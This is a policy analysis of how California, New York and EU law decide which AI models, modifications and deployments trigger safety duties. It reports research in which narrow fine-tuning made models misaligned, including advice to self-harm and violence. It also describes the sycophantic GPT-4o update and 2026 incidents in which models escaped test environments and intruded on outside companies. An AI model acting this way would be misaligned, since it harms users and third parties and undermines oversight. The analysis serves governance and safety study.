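California and New York determine which models their laws cover, then set the developer's duties according to the size of the company. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

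| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same compute threshold |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | The same revenue threshold |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
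| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. New York originally classed developers as large if they had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. The switch to revenue makes the test easier to check, but it could miss a well-funded laboratory that has a leading model and sells nothing.

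In California, every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations has only the reporting duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations has none of these duties, although the EU would presume that the same model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at roughly 10²⁵ operations, is about a factor of ten below the American threshold.

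### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers decide which companies to regulate by characteristics such as annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. The rules could still require a company to test its models, but they would apply whether or not any single model met a threshold of its own.

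They argue that compute thresholds become outdated because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning at the time of use. Rules about particular uses, however, burden many ordinary businesses and can miss what happens before a model is put to any of those uses. Some risks depend on the company itself. Its security affects whether weights are stolen, and a model that staff use to write the next model's code can do damage even if it has no outside customers.

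The most serious objection is that a small company may build a dangerous model. DeepSeek V4-Pro gives an idea of the sums involved. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, which are assumptions, the estimated pre-training compute costs

(9.7 × 10²⁴) / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $13 million.

This figure is just over 1% of the proposed threshold, but it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and post-training, so the real gap is much smaller. The leading companies also spend far more. But others tend to reproduce a leading capability more cheaply a year or two later, and a spending test will miss some of them. A compute threshold would also miss some, and lawmakers could add a capability test as a backstop.

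A spending test can also cover companies it isn't meant to. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on driverless cars without training a general-purpose model, so the law would have to define the relevant research carefully. Companies could also split their spending between subsidiaries, which is presumably why California counts affiliates. Rules that apply to the company cannot bind people who have already downloaded the model's weights.

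As with the management-system standards, good procedures don't show that a given product works. Company size is a sensible way to decide who must have a security team, an incident process and outside audits, but regulators who relied on it alone would learn too little about any one model. California's mixed approach is arguably better for now, though its revenue threshold has some of the same problems.

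### A hypothetical overdose

This incident is hypothetical and assumes that the laws of December 2026 do not change. In September 2028, a small firm launches an app in the EU, the United States and China to advise patients on their medicines. The firm rents the app's language model from a large American developer, which trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The app recommends ten times the correct dose of a heart medicine, and a patient ends up in hospital.

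| Law | What it would examine | What it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with medical device law | Whether the app passed its outside assessment and met the high-risk requirements | The model's effects in unrelated apps |
| EU product liability | Whether the app was less safe than the public may expect, and whether the model was a defective component | Whether anyone was careless |
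| US product liability, on Conway's reasoning | Whether a design flaw, such as the lack of a dose check, caused the injury | The wrong answer considered purely as words |
| China's Measures | Whether the provider met its duties for a public service and corrected the fault | The same tool used only by a hospital's staff |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Whether the developer had published and followed its safety framework | The overdose itself |
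| Carnegie proposal, if enacted | Whether the developer's testing and incident procedures were adequate | Compensation for the patient |

The overdose would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, even if the app injured 60 people at once. The law requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A wrong dose involves none of these, so the injured patients would have to rely on product liability law.

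## When does a modified model count as a new model?

Many of the duties described so far apply to "a model", and developers usually modify their models after launch. If a modified model counts as a new one, someone has to document it, and perhaps assess its risks, separately. EU law treats the company that built the model very differently from others who modify it.

### Changes by the original provider

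For the original provider, the European Commission considers a model to begin with the "large pre-training run". Under paragraph 23 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, anything the provider later does to the model, before or after launch, is part of the same model.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses another 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning over the following year. The total compute has doubled, and the model may have gone from answering questions to finishing long programming jobs by itself, but it is legally still the same model. The upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash would also legally be the same model, because the whole improvement came from post-training.

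After such a change, the provider still has to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model is in the systemic-risk class, continuously assess and reduce the risks. Later training also counts towards the compute total, so a model pre-trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then trained with another 5 × 10²⁴ can enter the systemic-risk class without becoming a new model.

The rule affects deadlines too. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this to a model's entire lifecycle. A company could therefore launch a model in July 2025, retrain it heavily in 2026 and keep the later deadline, while a rival that launched a weaker model in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

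An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April 2025, was stricter. It proposed that a provider's own modifications could create a "distinct model", with its own documentation and risk assessment. For the systemic-risk duties, the line was a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the basic duties it was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, because the draft still put the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²². The reinforcement learning in the example would have exceeded the systemic-risk line by a factor of 30.

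The final version dropped this idea. The Commission explained that developers distil, merge and retrain models in such an interlinked way that it is hard to say where one model ends. That is fair, and under the draft a leading company might have created a distinct model every few months. But outsiders can no longer expect a new assessment at a fixed point, and now depend on the provider's continuous assessment being thorough.

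It is also unclear what counts as another large pre-training run. A company that trains last year's weights on 20 trillion new tokens could call this further development of the old model or the foundational run of a new one, and the guidelines don't clearly rule out either description.

### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model, except the original provider and those working on its behalf. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (paragraph 62). Its indicator of a significant difference is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (paragraph 63).

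| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| It took 10²⁶ FLOP to train | About 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The last two lines are fallbacks for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. Each is a third of the compute threshold for one of the two classes of model. A modifier's duties can therefore depend on what the original provider discloses. For example, a firm that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used 5% of the original compute, which is well below the usual threshold. If the original figure is secret and the firm cannot estimate it, the same modification exceeds the fallback threshold.

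The thresholds are expensive to reach. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for DeepSeek, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $46 million. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use as much as a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter on people who modify large models.

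A modifier whose change exceeds the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

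The European Commission is not entirely consistent about how strict the one-third test is. Its guidelines treat meeting the threshold as an indication of a significant change, so a modification that uses less compute but has large effects could still count. In its answers to common questions, however, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Under that reading, a modification below the threshold could never count, even if it made the model dangerous.

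Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure that a modification complies when it doesn't create a new model. Several small modifications could also together exceed the threshold of a third of the original compute. If one firm adds 30% of the original compute and a second firm adds another 30% to the result, neither has reached the threshold, though together they have added 60%.

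Many companies fine-tune models through an API without holding the weights. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may matter in deciding who made the modification. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the lifecycle rule applies and no amount of fine-tuning creates a new model.

### What a small amount of training can do

The compute used to modify a model gives a reasonable first estimate of how much the modification added to the model's abilities. It is a much worse guide to what the model tends to do, as research on emergent misalignment has shown. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

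Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause.

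Other training data can have a larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The fine-tuning probably used a tiny amount of compute. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. If the financial examples came to 6 million tokens, which is an assumption, then

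fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

pre-training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The modification used 0.00004% of the original compute. Somebody would have to repeat it more than 800,000 times to reach a third.

Domingues and colleagues provide a more direct test of compute as a proxy, although they designed their study for another purpose. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, making a single pass through each dataset. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small adapter. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control with the same settings and prompts but good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. Each pair must have used roughly the same compute, so a regulator looking only at compute could not have told the harmful version from the harmless one.

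Betley's 20% and the 40.7% for Llama are not directly comparable. Most studies have another language model grade the answers, and the rate can change considerably with the grader, the cut-off and the handful of questions chosen. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, which some graders mistake for bad intent. Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these effects by scoring eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, and by also measuring competence and refusals. They excluded questions from the same field as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways, so a modifier could not tell from even a good overall score which risk had changed.

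The original provider may be able to foresee some of the damage from later fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning damaged alignment more on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning could help to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, a provider could look for weak points before it releases the weights, although it still would not know what data other people would use to fine-tune the model.

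A modifier can even change a model's behaviour without training it. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama then "steered" it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. This raised its honesty score to as much as 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning, and roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers. Steering doesn't update the weights, so its compute presumably counts as zero under the one-third rule. The researchers used steering to improve the model, but someone else could use it to make a model more harmful.

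The Commission can reasonably argue that systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, and that a chatbot that gives appalling financial advice is not a danger on that scale. A threshold low enough to cover these experiments would also turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. The argument is weaker when the original model has dangerous abilities and someone removes its training to refuse with little compute, because this can raise the systemic risk without adding any capability. The original provider's assessment before release is the sensible place to address that risk. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse as part of its own assessment. For other changes, using a short set of behavioural tests alongside the compute threshold would probably be an improvement, though someone would have to decide which behaviours matter.

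### Distillation, merging and quantisation

Some ways of changing a model fit poorly into a count of training operations.

A distilled model may start from weights separate from those of the parent model it imitates. In that case, it is either the product of its own pre-training run or a modification of the weights it started from, not a modification of the parent.

A model can pass behaviour to another model through training data that looks harmless. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A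 developer who inspected the data would have found only numbers, so it helps to know which model produced the training data as well as what the data contains.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The arithmetic takes very little compute, but in paragraph 121 the Commission includes the compute used to train the weights that go into the mix. Suppose two firms start from the same model, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ of its own training. Neither reaches a third, which would be about 2.7 × 10²⁴. A third firm then averages the two versions. Counting the shared original once, the merged model has a total of

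8 × 10²⁴ + 2 × (1.5 × 10²⁴) = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The added training comes to 3 × 10²⁴, which is also more than a third of the original. The firm that did the merging could thus become the provider of a model with systemic risk after a few minutes' work. It could object that paragraph 121 is about a model's total compute and that its own modification took almost none. The guidelines do not resolve this.

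Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It usually involves little or no training, so a downstream firm that quantises a model will almost never become its provider. That seems right in most cases, because the aim is to keep the model's behaviour the same. But the weights do change, so an evaluation of the full-precision version does not cover the quantised one. A quantised copy may also reach more people because it runs on ordinary computers, which would increase exposure even if its answers stayed the same.

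### Triggers that depend on effects

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems use a different test. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The amount of compute is irrelevant, so rewriting a CV sorter's system prompt could qualify if it made the tool less accurate, while a large planned retraining might not.

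A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25(1), anyone other than the provider who makes such a modification becomes the system's provider, and Mayer Brown notes that obligations can pass to distributors, importers or deployers in this way. A change of purpose can have the same effect. If a school starts using a general chatbot to score exams, it may become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. In the Commission's terms, the model and its provider stay the same.

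The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires a provider to update its risk report on a model when there are reasonable grounds to think that the justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. More post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use can each undermine that justification. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. This requirement fills much of the gap left by the lifecycle rule, at least for companies that signed the code.

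The code also lets a provider do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks. There must also be no known differences, including in safeguards and tendencies, that would materially raise the risk. A distilled or quantised version of a provider's own model is an obvious candidate. If the model qualifies, the provider can use lighter tests and doesn't need independent external evaluators. The condition about known differences is weak because a provider that hasn't tested for a change in tendencies may not know about one.

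California's SB 53 requires a report at the launch of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. A company can therefore tailor the test to its own models, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

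The companies' safety frameworks used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a new evaluation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

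Later versions rely more on judgement:

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Its examples include distilled models and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. They also include changes such as allowing users to fine-tune a model or publishing its weights.
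- Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, moved to regular risk reports, published every three to six months, that can cover several models at once.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for an assessment at a model's first external deployment, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Judgement suits post-training better than a numerical threshold does, since a small run can matter more than a large one. But outsiders can check a number more easily than whether an improvement was "material". The frameworks also mostly concern gains in dangerous capabilities, so a change in a model's character can go unnoticed.

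### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and doubts, and went along with impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the app used the name GPT-4o throughout.

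OpenAI explained in early May that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

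This update was one of several major ones that OpenAI had released under the same name since May 2024, and the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat them all as one model. OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, published ten days before the rollout, would not obviously have required a new assessment either, because it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Under SB 53, which came later, the answer would have depended on whether the update was "substantial" by OpenAI's own criteria. The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the case. It treats a material change in a model's tendencies as a possible reason to update the risk report, and it requires signatories to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, though OpenAI could still have argued that flattery did not amount to harmful manipulation.

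Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. A measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy made in March 2025 would have been accurate for the March snapshot but badly misleading about the model that ChatGPT's users were talking to on April 26.

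## What counts as deploying a model?

Many safety duties begin when a developer deploys a model, releases it or places it on the market. Laws and company policies define these events differently, and staff may use a model heavily for months before any of them clearly happens. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

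Access usually widens in steps. At first only the developer's staff use the model. The developer may then give it to outside testers and selected partners, offer a preview that it can change or withdraw at short notice, sell access through an API, and put the model in a public product. The developer gives up the most control by publishing the weights. Some developers skip steps or take several at once, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro.

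The idea of a range comes from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are fully closed, gradual release, a hosted interface, an API, downloadable weights and fully open. Keeping a model more closed helps its developer prevent misuse but makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims. The gradient measures outsiders' access, so staff-only use is at the bottom. That order makes sense for misuse by the public, but it doesn't rank overall danger, because staff may let an agent work without the product's filters on company code and servers that no customer could reach.

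### Placing on the market and putting into service

The AI Act does not define "deployment". Most of its duties depend on one of two other events:

- Placing on the market is the first time anyone makes a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.
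- Putting into service is supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it first or for the provider's own use in the EU.

Only a system can be put into service, which matters for internal use. Neither definition mentions the number of customers or how finished the product is. So a developer that, as part of its business, lets five German companies try a free beta version of its model has probably placed the model on the market.

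The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market (paragraph 53). In eight of them, outsiders get access for the first time, through a software library, an API, a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, a web chatbot or a mobile app. In the ninth, the company uses the model only internally, but for work that either is "essential" to something it supplies to outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU.

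The Commission does not explain "essential". A model that checks every payment for a bank's customers would seem to qualify, while one that drafts the minutes of staff meetings would not. A developer that uses an unreleased model to rank job applicants in Dublin affects their rights, so that use would be covered whether or not it is essential. Coding agents are harder to classify, because a developer could usually write its software without them, though more slowly.

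The ninth example also goes a little further than the Act. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission has turned this exemption into a rule that internal use counts as placing on the market if it fails those conditions. The recital doesn't quite say that, and it is hard to see what the company has "supplied" if the model stays inside the company.

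A developer can also become a provider in the EU when another company launches a product there that contains its model. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Brazilian customer, which builds it into an app and launches the app in the EU. The Commission would treat the American company as the model's provider unless that company had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, in which case the Brazilian customer would be the provider.

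### The research exclusions and internal use

The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and it could apply to a model indefinitely. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development only until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

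Whether the Act covers internal deployment is an open question, according to Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises four arguments that it does:

- A developer that gives its own staff in the EU an internal system is putting that system into service, since the definition includes "own use".
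- A developer that uses a system in its own business may also be placing it on the market, since the definition includes supply for use in a commercial activity.
- The Act applies to deployers in the EU, which could include EU-based developers, or the EU staff of foreign ones, using an internal system.
- The Act applies to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it could apply when a system runs in California and staff in Paris use the results.

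One objection is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market and never mentions putting a model into service. Pistillo replies that internal use nearly always involves a system built around the model. Under Recital 97, putting that system into service also places the model on the market.

A developer could also rely on Article 2(6) and describe its internal agents as research tools. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow because research must be the sole purpose of both training and use, and because Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work on a laboratory scale that isn't aimed at developing a product. A model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks would pass this test, but an agent that helps train the company's next commercial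 model would not. The Commission could, however, read "scientific" more broadly. He reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, even an internal one.

These arguments are stronger for systems than for models. A coding agent that staff use in a Paris office fits the definition of putting into service fairly well, but this triggers few duties because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. The duties on systemic risk attach to the model. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to extend them to internal use, but the same recital exempts purely internal processes. An agent that staff use for AI research could fall within that exemption unless the research is essential to the company's products, which it may be if the company's main product is its next model.

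Pistillo separates this question from the duties that apply before launch to a model the Act covers. Providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to report how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A signatory that plans to sell a model therefore has to account for its earlier use by staff, so the gap concerns powerful models that a company never intends to sell.

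### Agents that escaped from tests

The AI Office may soon have to settle some of these questions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

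On October 14, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On October 9, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already described the Office's first requests to leading developers. Those requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

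*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had since changed. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

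Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

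Scannell's argument about the escape itself fits the Act's wording better than the Commission's does. Placing on the market and putting into service are both forms of supply, and nobody supplied these agents to the organisations they broke into. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The Act includes an effect on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, but does not list it as an event that starts a provider's duties.

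The Commission's stronger argument is its lifecycle rule, which treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk cover that whole lifecycle. If an escaped agent ran on an unreleased version of a model already on sale, the provider had arguably placed that model on the market before the test, and Article 2(8) no longer applied. If the launch came after the incident, the Commission could still ask whether the provider had managed the risks during development. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be weakest for a separately trained model that the developer never put on the market.

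The duty to report serious incidents raises the same problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape, in May, involving the software repository RubyGems. The Commission therefore seems to think that at least some duties already apply to models under test.

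Even if the Commission wins this argument and uses its powers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, the company can comply and keep testing the model elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could also say they had shut down that model and were now using a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out what they might require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the safety problems. Unlike a sales ban, that would address the testing itself.

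### "Deploy" in American law

California's SB 53 separates making a model available to others from using it internally, a distinction the AI Act does not draw as clearly. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Use by the developer's own staff is therefore never deployment, and the developer does not have to publish the report required on deploying a new frontier model while only its staff use it.

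SB 53 regulates internal use by large frontier developers anyway. Their published frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also review their safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give the state some information about models that aren't for sale, though the public doesn't necessarily see them.

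The law is less demanding about escapes. A loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can also qualify, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company's servers could well meet neither set of conditions.

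The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as supplying it, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so a developer whose staff used the model for ordinary office work would have deployed it. The amended Act follows California's approach and treats internal use as a risk to manage, not as a form of deployment.

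| Who has access | On the EU market? | Deployed under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Yes, in the Commission's view, if essential to a service for others or if it affects people's rights | No |
| Outside testers before launch | Probably not | No, if evaluation is the main purpose |
| A few business partners | Yes, if any of them receives it commercially in the EU | Yes |
| Anyone, through a free preview | Yes, if offered in the EU | Yes |
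| Anyone, through a paid API or app | Yes, if offered in the EU | Yes |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | Yes, if offered commercially in the EU, even for free | Yes |

The federal government has added a step before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. Under SB 53, showing a model to government testers would not normally count as deployment,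 but it may now determine whether the developer deploys the model at all.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos

Company promises often depend on deployment too, and the company can choose how to define it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental", first to paying subscribers and within days to users of the free app. It did not publish a model card, the document that normally accompanies a release, until mid-April. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, but that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback and it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

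In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the safety commitments that AI companies had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. They argued that a model is deployed once the public can use it. Google, which had labelled the model a preview, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. A preview has some advantages, since the developer can withdraw it quickly and customers know not to build much on it. But the label did not reduce the number of people using the model, so the critics' definition is better for assessing exposure. The label would also have made no difference under the AI Act's definition, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun when the model became available in March 2025.

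Anthropic did nearly the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It published a long system card even though the public could not use the model. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before giving many of its own staff access to an early version, so it treated internal use as a decision that needs its own evidence.

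The restricted release was still mostly commercial, so supplying any partner in the EU would have placed the model on the market there. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. Supplying an agency for testing might not count, because it is arguably not a commercial activity. Agence Europe also reported that members of the European Parliament worried that EU rules could not deal with models like Mythos, and that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, responded by pointing to the office's coming powers to demand access for evaluation and, in extreme cases, to restrict a model's availability in Europe. The power to demand access is probably more useful here. Restricting sales does little about a model that its developer already withholds from most customers, and someone elsewhere could still misuse it to attack European networks.

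### What the companies now count

The main safety frameworks have all moved towards including some internal use:

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to models it plans to deploy externally and to "significant" agents deployed only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Models at its "Critical" capability level need safeguards even during development.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a review of the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches a relevant capability threshold. For thresholds on automating AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal deployments.
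- Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, includes internally deployed models in its risk reports if they could add significant risk beyond that of its public models.

The extensions are sensible, because a model that automates AI research may do most of its work before any customer sees it. But each depends on a word such as "significant" or "large-scale", and none of the companies says how many staff, agents or hours of internal use would qualify. Outsiders can see when a product goes on sale, but they usually learn that internal deployment has begun only when the company tells them.

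## What is inside the configuration that evaluators test?

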